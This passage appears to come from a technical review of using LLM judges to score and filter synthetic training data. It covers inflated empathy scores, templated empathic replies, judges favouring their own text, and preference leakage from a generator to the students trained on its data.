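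A developer who selected these replies by helpfulness would therefore have been unlikely to remove the ones that endorsed a doubtful interpretation. The same could happen with a judge that gives one overall score for empathy, though Chi and colleagues didn't test this. Scoring endorsement separately avoids the problem and takes little extra work. The score shouldn't lead to automatic rejection, because sometimes the roommate really is being cruel and the user deserves to hear it.

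### Inflated scores

LLM judges also tend to give model-written replies higher empathy scores than people do. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 counselling conversations, each with one reply by a person and nine by models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. To limit self-preference, they left out each judge's ratings of its own replies.

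| Judge | Experts' average for empathy | Judge's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.96 | 4.78 | +0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.99 | 4.70 | +0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.05 | 4.69 | +0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.99 | 4.57 | +0.58 |

Three of the four judges inflated empathy more than any other quality, while Gemini inflated helpfulness slightly more. For informativeness, the differences ranged from −0.14 to +0.46. One possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that the judges reward conventional signs of empathy, such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this", while clinicians who have read many such sentences want something more specific.

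The judges seemed to rank the models well for empathy, with intraclass correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 for consistency. The correlations were only 0.29 to 0.50 for absolute agreement, which counts inflated scores as error. Even the high figures are uncertain because each is based on the average scores of only nine models, and the confidence interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

A filter depends on how well a judge rates single replies, which none of these results show. Badawi and colleagues also report the mean squared error, which must have been calculated from single replies because it is far too large to have come from the averages. For Claude's empathy scores it is 1.18. Claude's constant inflation of 0.64 points accounts for 0.64², or 0.41, of this. The remaining 0.77 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.88 points, and the figures for the other three judges are between 0.85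 and 0.90. So even after a developer had corrected for a judge's leniency, its scores would typically differ from the experts' by nearly a point on a five-point scale. Some of that difference is noise in the experts' own ratings.

The inflation isn't always constant either. She and colleagues had several models write 100 dialogues each in the format of their Japanese dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them, and so did crowdworkers, three to a dialogue. These are the results for general empathy, meaning how warmly the supporter acknowledges the patient's feelings:

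| Model that wrote the dialogues | Gemini's average | Human average | Correlation on single dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | Undefined |
| DeepSeek (distilled, 32B) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp, trained on the dataset | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow, trained on the dataset | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

Gemini gave all 100 of GPT-o3-pro's dialogues a 5, so their correlation with human scores couldn't be calculated. People rated these dialogues no higher than DeepSeek's, but a filter based on Gemini's score would keep all of them, including the ones people disliked. Gemini overrated the best model's dialogues and underrated those of weaker models, so subtracting a fixed amount from its scores wouldn't help. Its scores for how well the reply fitted the patient's exact emotion averaged 4.99, and their correlation with human scores was 0.16, which could easily be chance.

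The researchers read the dialogues where Gemini's ratings and people's differed most. GPT-o3-pro's replies were polite and constructive. One pointed out the patient's mistake and said it wasn't too late to correct it. The human raters wanted the supporter to acknowledge the distress first, and felt that such advice added pressure. When asked, Gemini's explanation of its scores cited formality, accurate information and suitable advice. That explanation is weak evidence, and less convincing than the researchers' own reading of the dialogues, because Tapwal and colleagues found that irrelevant labels can change an LLM judge's explanation without changing its verdict.

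Their finding is in tension with the one on endorsement. These crowdworkers marked replies down for moving too quickly to a constructive view. Chi and colleagues count such a view as part of Reframe, which their therapist's replies did more of. A developer who adjusted a judge to match crowdworkers might end up with training data whose replies comfort people well but rarely challenge them. It would be safer to collect separate human ratings for comfort and reframing, then decide how much of each the student should learn.

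### Could selecting for empathy multiply one formula?

People generally like model-written empathy. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), 500 online participants rated replies to Reddit posts from people looking for support. On a five-point scale, replies by three models averaged 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a degree in psychology or a related field.

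The researchers then examined how the replies were built by dividing each one into tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating a feeling, giving advice or sharing a similar experience. They represented each of the ten tactics with a letter, such as P for paraphrasing and V for validation, so that each reply became a sequence of letters, and searched for a pattern that would fit as many of the sequences as possible.

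Most of the models' replies followed one template. The reply may open with an expression of feeling ("I'm so sorry to hear that"). It then paraphrases and validates what the person said, and may add encouragement. Next come advice and information, which it connects to the person's situation, followed by more reassurance and more advice. This template matched 83% to 90% of the replies by the three models and 40% of those by people. To check that they hadn't fitted the template to one dataset, the researchers applied it to new replies by three newer models and to popular Reddit comments. It matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the comments.

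Part of this difference arises because each model wrote all its replies from a single prompt, while the human replies came from many people with their own habits. But many synthetic datasets also come from one model and a few prompts, so the comparison fairly represents what a developer would get.

If judges score templated replies higher than others, selecting for empathy would make a dataset more uniform. Suppose 80% of a generator's replies follow the template. The judge gives a 5 to half of these and to a quarter of the rest, and the developer keeps only the 5s. Out of 100 replies, 40 templated ones and 5 others remain, so the template's share rises to 89%. If the student model learned these proportions and wrote the next dataset, the same filter would raise the share to 94%.

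This risk is an inference. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared models with people, but they didn't report whether a model's templated replies score higher than its other replies, or train a student model on selected replies. People may like the models' replies for other reasons, such as their clear and careful writing. Human ratings also may not predict LLM judges' scores, though the inflated scores above suggest that judges rate this style at least as highly as people do.

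A judge that reads one reply at a time can't detect that thousands of others have the same structure. To check whether filtering favors that structure, a developer can have a model label the tactics in a few hundred replies from before and after filtering. If the structure becomes more common, the developer could limit how many replies in the dataset use it.

The choice of rubric matters too. Lend an Ear's rubric would reward the template's opening, because it gives credit for validating and paraphrasing. But it also gives credit for questions that invite the person to say more, which appeared in only 1% to 11% of the first three models' replies. It counts unsolicited advice as a fault, and 89% to 99% of those replies gave advice, though some of the Reddit users had presumably asked for it. Gemini agreed well with experts on both points, with a kappa of 0.86 for encouraging elaboration and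 0.66 for advice. A filter that weighted these two scores more heavily than general warmth would probably keep more replies that depart from the template.

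## Do models rate their own text too highly?

If a model overrates its own text when it acts as the judge, a filter with a fixed cut-off keeps too many bad examples, and a dataset that combines several generators ends up with too much of the judge's own text. This bias is hard to measure because the judge's text may deserve its high scores.

### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 7B on news summaries. Each model summarized 1,000 articles from each of two datasets that already included human-written summaries. It then compared its own summary with another one, without being told who had written which. The researchers showed the model each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that it chose its own summary.

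Comparing two models' choices can reveal self-preference without human ratings. If GPT-4 chooses its own summary over GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 0.6, an unbiased GPT-3.5 should choose its own with a probability of about 0.4, since both are comparing the same summaries. In the experiment, the two probabilities added up to more than 1 for each pair of models, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own text.

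The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent, with GPT-4 picking out its own with 73.5% accuracy. To find out whether recognition causes self-preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. Versions that were better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear.

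Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove causation. The training made the models more confident in pairwise judgements, and it may have taught them to pick their own summary whenever a prompt contains two, whatever the question. A test with labelled summaries provides some further evidence. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even if the label was wrong. On the other dataset, and for Llama 2, swapping the labels made no clear difference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that such labels bias verdicts in both directions. Developers can easily avoid this bias by not naming the generator in the judge's prompt.

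Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that LLM judges favor their own text because it is easy for them to predict, which doesn't require them to recognize it. They found significant self-preference in GPT-4, then compared LLM and human ratings of texts with different perplexity. The judges rated low-perplexity texts, which they could easily predict, significantly higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. If this explanation is right, replacing the judge with another model would help only if the generator's text were less predictable to the new judge.

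### When the judge's own text really is better

A strong model may prefer its own text because that text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates quality from bias by using mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and programming tasks, whose answers can be checked. Each of 11 judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared its own answers with those of seven other models.

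Judges that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82, and those choices were mostly correct. In maths comparisons where only one answer was right, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were correct. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in maths, 73% for the knowledge questions and 63% for programming. Llama-3.3-70B, also a large model, chose its own wrong maths answer only 34% of the time, about as often as the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

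A judge can be correct in 97% of the cases where it prefers its own answer and still miss most of its own errors, because a strong model makes few. Suppose it compares its own answer with another in 100 cases where exactly one of the two is right, and its own is right in 96. It picks its own answer in 92 of those 96 cases, and in three of the four where its own is wrong. It is then correct in 92 of the 95 cases where it picks its own answer, but it has missed three of its four errors. The share of errors missed matters more for a filter, because a filter is supposed to catch errors.

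Because ratings of coherence and empathy can't be checked against an answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote of three unrelated "gold judges" (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a stand-in for true quality. A judge's bias is the share of comparisons it awards to its own text minus the share the gold judges award to that text.

Comparison with gold judges can reverse a finding of self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when comparing them with Llama-3.1-70B's, giving itself 52.3% of the wins while the gold judges gave it 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' ratings alone would have suggested that Qwen favored itself.

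By this measure, larger models were less biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B awarded itself 41.7 percentage points more than the gold judges did, and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1 points more. But the gold judges aren't accurate enough for a difference of two points to mean much. In a check on 100 comparisons, people gave one of two models 63% of the wins and the gold judges gave it 66%, but the people and the gold judges agreed on only 74 comparisons (a kappa of about 0.43). The measure also misses any bias that the gold judges share with the judge being tested.

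### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

The two studies seem to disagree about large models. In one, large models often defended their own wrong answers, and in the other they were barely biased. A formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, helps to explain this:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − d)

Here *a* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own text deserves to win, *d* is how often the judge prefers its own text in those comparisons, and *u* is how often it prefers its own text when the other text is better. The first part of the formula represents undeserved wins for the judge's own text, and the second represents deserved wins that the judge didn't give it.

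Suppose that *a* is 0.6, *d* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.4. The judge prefers its own text in 70% of comparisons:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70

Its text deserved to win in only 60%, so the bias is 0.10. This is 0.16 of unearned credit minus 0.06 of unrecognised merit.

The two parts can cancel. If *d* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.3, each part is 0.12 and the bias is 0, although the judge still prefers its own text in 30% of the cases where the other text is better. The gold-judge study measures this net bias, while the study with checkable answers also reports *u* separately. A strong model can have a high *u* and almost no net bias, because its text is rarely the worse one.

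Under this formula, a judge can also appear biased when it is only guessing. If a weak model's text should win 10% of the time and the model picks at random, its bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40, or 40 points, which is close to the 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### Are judges unsure about questions they got wrong?

A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. It will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer, but it might just as easily choose anyone else's. Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this:

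1. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly.
2. The judge compares the two answers, and they record the probability that it chooses its own.
3. They replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the correct one, and run the comparison again.
4. They subtract the second probability from the first.

The second comparison contains none of the judge's own text, so self-preference can't explain a vote for the wrong answer. For tasks without right and wrong answers, such as summarization, other models judge which texts are worse than the reference.

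The researchers applied this control to the data or methods of four earlier studies, including Panickssery and colleagues' and the two 2025 studies described above. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, on average. About half of the results remained statistically significant.

The table shows some of these results as the average probability of choosing the worse answer. The middle column is the difference between the other two.

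| Judge and task | Own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, programming | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
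| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B chose the worse answer about half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's. It was apparently guessing, so its large bias in the gold-judge study is weak evidence of self-preference.

The average of 10.4% understates how much self-preference remains in strong judges. It seems to be a plain average over 50 of the paper's 54 results, and it includes judges that rated other models' wrong answers above their own, which cancel out some of the judges with clear self-preference. After the control, between 31% and 40% of the measured self-preference remained for Qwen2.5-72B, and 36% remained for Llama-3.3-70B on the knowledge questions. These figures are imprecise because strong models make few errors, and Qwen2.5-72B's maths result is based on only 20.

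Some of what remains may not be a preference for the judge's own text. Suppose a judge wrongly calculates that the answer is 12. When it checks its solution, it may repeat the mistake and accept 12, but the same mistake wouldn't lead it to accept another model's wrong answer of 18. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this by using only wrong answers that matched the judge's own final answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average difference across the three tasks fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points. That drop fits the explanation, though it could be due to chance. A judge used as a filter misses the error either way, but the cause affects the remedy, because hiding or changing the style of the text wouldn't stop a judge from repeating a miscalculation.

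The control is less convincing for open-ended tasks, where it matches two texts only on having lost to the reference. One may have lost narrowly and the other badly. This could explain the odd GPT-4 result, because the replacement summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than GPT-4's. The result weakens the early evidence that GPT-4 overrates its own summaries, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 underrates them.

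After the control, more self-preference remained on open-ended tasks (about 32% for truthfulness and 21% for general instructions) than on maths (1%). Judges may favour their own text more when quality is a matter of opinion, but looser matching could produce the same pattern. Human ratings of both losing texts would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Reasoning first and steering

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. On maths, the rate fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34% to 21% for Llama-3.3-70B. But reasoning helps a judge find the right answer, so it should reduce votes for wrong answers from any model. The lower rates therefore don't show that self-preference has fallen.

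Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and describe the evidence that reasoning helps as limited and inconsistent. The difference between the judge's own wrong answers and other models' was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and task. For Qwen2.5-14B on maths, however, it rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The two versions of the experiment used different sets of wrong answers, 28 and 122 in this case, so chance may explain some of the change. Reasoning is still worthwhile for checkable errors, because a more accurate judge makes a better filter even if it is no more impartial.

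A more direct approach is to change the judge's internal activations. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used three unrelated models to decide when its preference for its own summary was justified. The study then built steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the judge's activations as it runs. One method averages the difference between the activations behind unbiased and biased verdicts. The other searches for a vector that makes the unbiased verdict more likely.

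Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the unjustified votes for the judge's own summary, while warning the judge about self-preference in the prompt changed none. But these vectors also changed 47% to 93% of the justified votes. If 70 of a judge's 100 votes for its own summary were justified, each of the three vectors would correct 29 votes, but the most selective would also wrongly change 33 and the least selective 65.

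These vectors seem to bias the judge against its own text more than they make it fair. Training the judge on examples of good and bad verdicts worked better overall. It changed 49% of the unjustified votes and 11% of the justified ones, which in the same example means correcting 15 votes and spoiling 8. The experiment covered only one small judge and one dataset. A developer with access to a second model would probably find it easier to use that model as the judge than to steer the first one.

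### Do pointwise scores have the same bias?

Most of this evidence comes from pairwise comparison, but filters usually score one text at a time. Panickssery and colleagues also had their models rate single summaries from 1 to 5. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed signs of self-preference, while Llama 2 gave similar scores to every source. All three models were worse at recognising their own summaries when they saw one summary instead of two, which is a reason to expect less self-preference when texts are scored one at a time.

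*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with newer models. Twelve models answered prompts and then judged all the answers, usually against one yes-or-no criterion at a time. Some criteria came from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Others were tests from the benchmark LiveCodeBench that code had to pass.

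The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge shows no self-preference, though it may still be lenient with every model.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were clearly significant. The researchers compared scoring formats only on the open-weight judges. Self-preference was much stronger when these judges compared two answers directly than when they scored each criterion separately. It was about the same when they gave one overall score for the share of criteria met. Pairwise results therefore probably overstate self-preference in filters that score one answer at a time.

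Pointwise scoring doesn't always stop a model from rating its own text too highly. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, and about 2% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed, a ratio of 20. GPT-5's few failures may have been harder to spot, so a second comparison used only tests that both GPT-5 and the similarly capable GPT-oss-120B had failed. The ratio was still about 7. GPT-5 may have misread a problem in the same way when writing the program and when judging it. The same could happen with synthetic data if a model misunderstands a scenario when writing a dialogue and again when scoring it.

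The ratings closest to empathy and naturalness come from HealthBench, whose criteria for medical conversations include tone and clarity as well as accuracy. These ratings have no answer key, so a majority vote of five models served as the standard.

| Judge | Own failed criteria it passed | Unrelated models' failed criteria it passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 |
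| Qwen 3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |

Some judges were stricter with their own answers, so a developer can't assume that a judge favors its own text or correct every judge's scores by the same amount. A judge with a low ratio also isn't necessarily a good one. GPT-5 had the highest ratio of the five but missed far fewer failures in its own answers than Gemma 3 4B did in other models' answers. The comparison somewhat favors Claude and Qwen because their votes were part of the standard.

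The paper says self-preference was stronger on subjective topics such as communication, but the evidence for this is thin. Its estimate for criteria with the theme "communication" is a factor of 6.5, with a plausible range of about 1.1 to 38. The benchmark also labels criteria by the quality they test, and self-preference was no stronger on criteria that tested communication quality than on those that tested accuracy. This suggests self-preference isn't necessarily worse for tone than for facts, though these were pass-or-fail judgments, which differ from scoring naturalness from 1 to 5.

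Pombal and colleagues' results are also relevant to the two early explanations, familiarity and recognition. If familiarity were the whole cause, self-preference should disappear among texts of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable texts, it disappeared on IFEval, nearly disappeared on HealthBench (a ratio of 1.03) and persisted on LiveCodeBench (1.48). Recognition fits the LiveCodeBench results better. The ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. This doesn't show that recognition caused the errors, because programs typical of a model may also contain its typical mistakes.

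More reasoning didn't lower the ratio here either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio on IFEval rose from 0.98 at its default setting to about 1.6 with additional reasoning, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. The ratio can rise while errors fall if the judge improves more on other models' answers than on its own.

Because the bias varies so much between judges and tasks, a developer should measure it with the rubric the filter will use. People can rate a few hundred texts from the judge's own model and as many from a model outside its family, since judges can also overrate text from related models. Suppose people give both sets an average of 4.1, while the judge gives its own text 4.6 and the other text 4.3. The judge overrates text by 0.2 points in general and its own text by another 0.3. Ideally, the developer should compare texts that people rated equally, because a judge may overrate good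 texts more than bad ones, whichever model wrote them.

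## What happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote the data?

A student model picks up some of its generator's habits along with the content of the training data. If GPT-4o writes the data and later judges the student, it scores text that resembles its own. Preference leakage is a judge's tendency to favour a student because its training data came from the judge or a related model. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own text. A developer can avoid self-preference by never letting a model score what it wrote, but that rule doesn't prevent preference leakage, because the student wrote the text being scored.

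In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe three ways in which a generator and a judge can be related. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, meaning that a developer made it by training the other model further or by training a model on the other's output. Or they can belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which probably share much of their design and training data. Outsiders often can't tell whether two models are related, since most developers don't disclose their training data.

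### The main experiment

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They trained Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B separately on each set of answers, which gave six student models. They used versions of the two models without instruction training, since that training might already have included another model's text.

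Students with the same base model but different generators then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). The generators acted as judges and compared the answers in pairs. For each student, let *r* be its win rate under the related judge and *m* the average of its win rates under the two judges:

leakage score = average of (r − m) / m over the two students

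If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other, *m* is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, while GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%. The two parts of the score, 19.9% and 16.9%, average 18.4%. Each judge picked its own student as the winner, so a developer using these results to choose a generator would have chosen a different one with each judge.

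| Generators, also the judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
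| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The score compares two judges only with each other, so it can't show which of them is biased. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini, for example, could come entirely from Gemini's bias. Three human annotators therefore compared answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Measured against their majority votes, Gemini was the most biased towards its students and LLaMA the least, which fits the high scores of every pair that includes Gemini.

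For the same reason, a score near zero doesn't prove that two judges are fair. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 may give high scores to the same kinds of text, in which case switching between them would change little even if people disagreed with both.

In further tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average scores were 10% to 15% when the other judge was GPT-4o or Gemini and close to zero when it was LLaMA. Leakage also appeared with Chinese data and questions, at 32.1% compared with 25.7% in English. The exact values are less certain than the general pattern, since rewording the judge's prompt raised one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%. Differences of a few points between conditions therefore don't mean much.

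### What raises or lowers the leakage score?

Most of the follow-up tests used Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. A closer relation between generator and judge generally produced more leakage:

| Relation between generator and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
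| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

To test inheritance, Li and colleagues took a student model trained on the judge's answers, used it to write a new dataset, and trained a second student on that dataset. The leakage was almost as strong, even though the second student was not trained on any of the judge's text. A developer who generates data with a small open model could therefore have this problem without using the judge as a generator.

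A judge can also inherit preferences from the model whose ratings it was trained on. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a Mistral-7B judge trained on GPT-4's ratings and feedback ranked GPT-4's answers too highly.

In the family tests, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the judges from the same series as the models that wrote the data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the judges from a different series. The researchers attribute the drop in the score from 8.9% to 2.8% to differences in design and training data. But the older models are also weaker judges, and a judge that often guesses gives win rates closer to 50%, which lowers the score even if its preferences are the same.

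Leakage also rose with the share of related synthetic data. The researchers tested shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, mixed with human-written text or text from many other models, and found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

Smaller students tended to show more leakage, perhaps because they learn a generator's surface patterns more easily than its reasoning. The effect of size was modest. Among the LLaMA-3 students, the leakage score fell from 26.8% with 1 billion parameters to 23.4% with 8 billion. Among the Qwen-2.5 students, it was highest at 3 billion (35.4%) and still 27.9% at 14 billion.

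Training method made a larger difference. The score was 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the generator's answers, and 5.2% for direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from choices between two answers. Putting four of the generator's answers in the prompt, without training on them, gave −2.7%. The researchers suggest that preference optimisation makes a model less likely to memorise its data. A simpler explanation is that the generators only chose between sampled answers in the preference optimisation experiment, so the student had much less of their writing to copy.

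Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming. It was also weaker when the judge's reasons concerned completeness than when they concerned fairness. The paper says in one sentence that objective questions are more affected, but its results show the opposite. Ratings of naturalness and empathy are probably among the more vulnerable, although the experiment didn't test either separately.

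### Why style is the suspected carrier

The judges' preference for their students apparently didn't come from recognising them. When asked which of two answers came from a model trained on the judge's data, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and LLaMA 29.8%. Guessing would give 50%. When the judges saw a single answer, their accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 53.2%.

The students' answers still contained recognisable traces of their generators. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to identify which of three students had written an answer, and it was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The same traces may influence the judges even if they cannot identify the source.

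To find out which traces matter, the researchers had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers, removing distinctive style, formatting or wording while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge in this test.

| Judges | Original answers | Style removed | Format removed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
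| GPT and LLaMA | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format cut the leakage by about half for the GPT and Gemini pair and by less than a quarter for the LLaMA and Gemini pair. This is good evidence that surface features account for some of the preference. It is weaker evidence about which features matter, because any rewrite by Qwen probably makes both answers sound more like Qwen, whatever the instruction was.

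A judge may like these features because they are familiar. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 compare answers by other models, some from the judge's own family. Because a judge might choose its family's answers for their quality, they compared how often different judges chose the same family's answers. All four judges favoured their own family, choosing its answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than the other judges did.

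The judges also predicted text from their own family more accurately, giving each token a typical probability of about 50%, against 25% for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove predictability causes the preference, and they didn't study student models. But text from a student that has copied its generator's phrasing is probably easier for that generator to predict, so the same explanation could apply to preference leakage.

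### Evidence from newer models

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* includes a small test with current models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 coaching dialogues for dental hygiene students. The researchers trained Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score the trained models. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew.

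On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's lead over GPT rose from 0.06 to 0.17 for the Qwen student but fell from 0.20 to 0.15 for the Granite student. None of the seven criteria showed the expected change for both students, so the researchers found no support for bias towards the data's source.

This test could easily miss preference leakage. Even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's text, and 1,000 dialogues may be enough to teach a student Claude's style. The comparison measures only whether the bias grows beyond that point. No student was trained on another generator's data, and GPT-6.1 Sol was unusually strict on several criteria, which makes it a poor reference. The correctness scores have a further problem, because the judges compared each answer with one Claude wrote.

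Other studies trained no student models but tested whether judges favour models from their own company or family. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did too, by 0.39 and 0.35 points, so Claude's scores show no sign of favouritism. *AURA-Eval* (2026) replaced one member of a three-judge panel whenever it came from the same company as the model under test. The share of behaviour that the panel rated safe fell in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Favouritism would produce such falls, but each was small enough to be chance.

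*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, reports instead that most of its judges favoured answers by the same or a related model more strongly than people and six unrelated judges did. These judges compared two answers directly, which the earlier evidence on self-preference suggests produces more bias than scoring one answer at a time.

The clearest effect with recent models comes from *RankJudge* (2026), which tests whether judges can find the worse of two conversations and name its flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations, and ranked second of 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from 11th to third, while the order of the other 19 hardly changed. A model seems to be better at identifying flaws that it planted itself. Using one current model as both writer and judge can therefore still distort a result, although this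 effect isn't preference leakage.

### When one family writes, filters and evaluates

Many developers would find it convenient to use one model family for the whole pipeline. The judge would then be related to the model that wrote the data, which could distort three steps. Researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others.

| Step | Possible effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
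| Filtering | The judge keeps too many bad texts by its own family | Measured, but varies by judge and task |
| Training | The student learns the generator's style | Measured with a classifier |
| Training on filtered data | The filter strengthens the features the judge likes | Not measured directly |
| Evaluation | The judge overrates the student | Measured, mostly with models from 2024 |
| The whole pipeline | The effects add up | Not measured |

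The effect of filtering on leakage is hard to predict. Suppose a developer trains one student on all the generated dialogues and another on only those that scored 5. Both learn the generator's style, so some of the bias should cancel when a related judge compares them. But the filter may have kept the dialogues that best match the judge's preferences. The judge could then score the second student higher even if people wouldn't notice an improvement.

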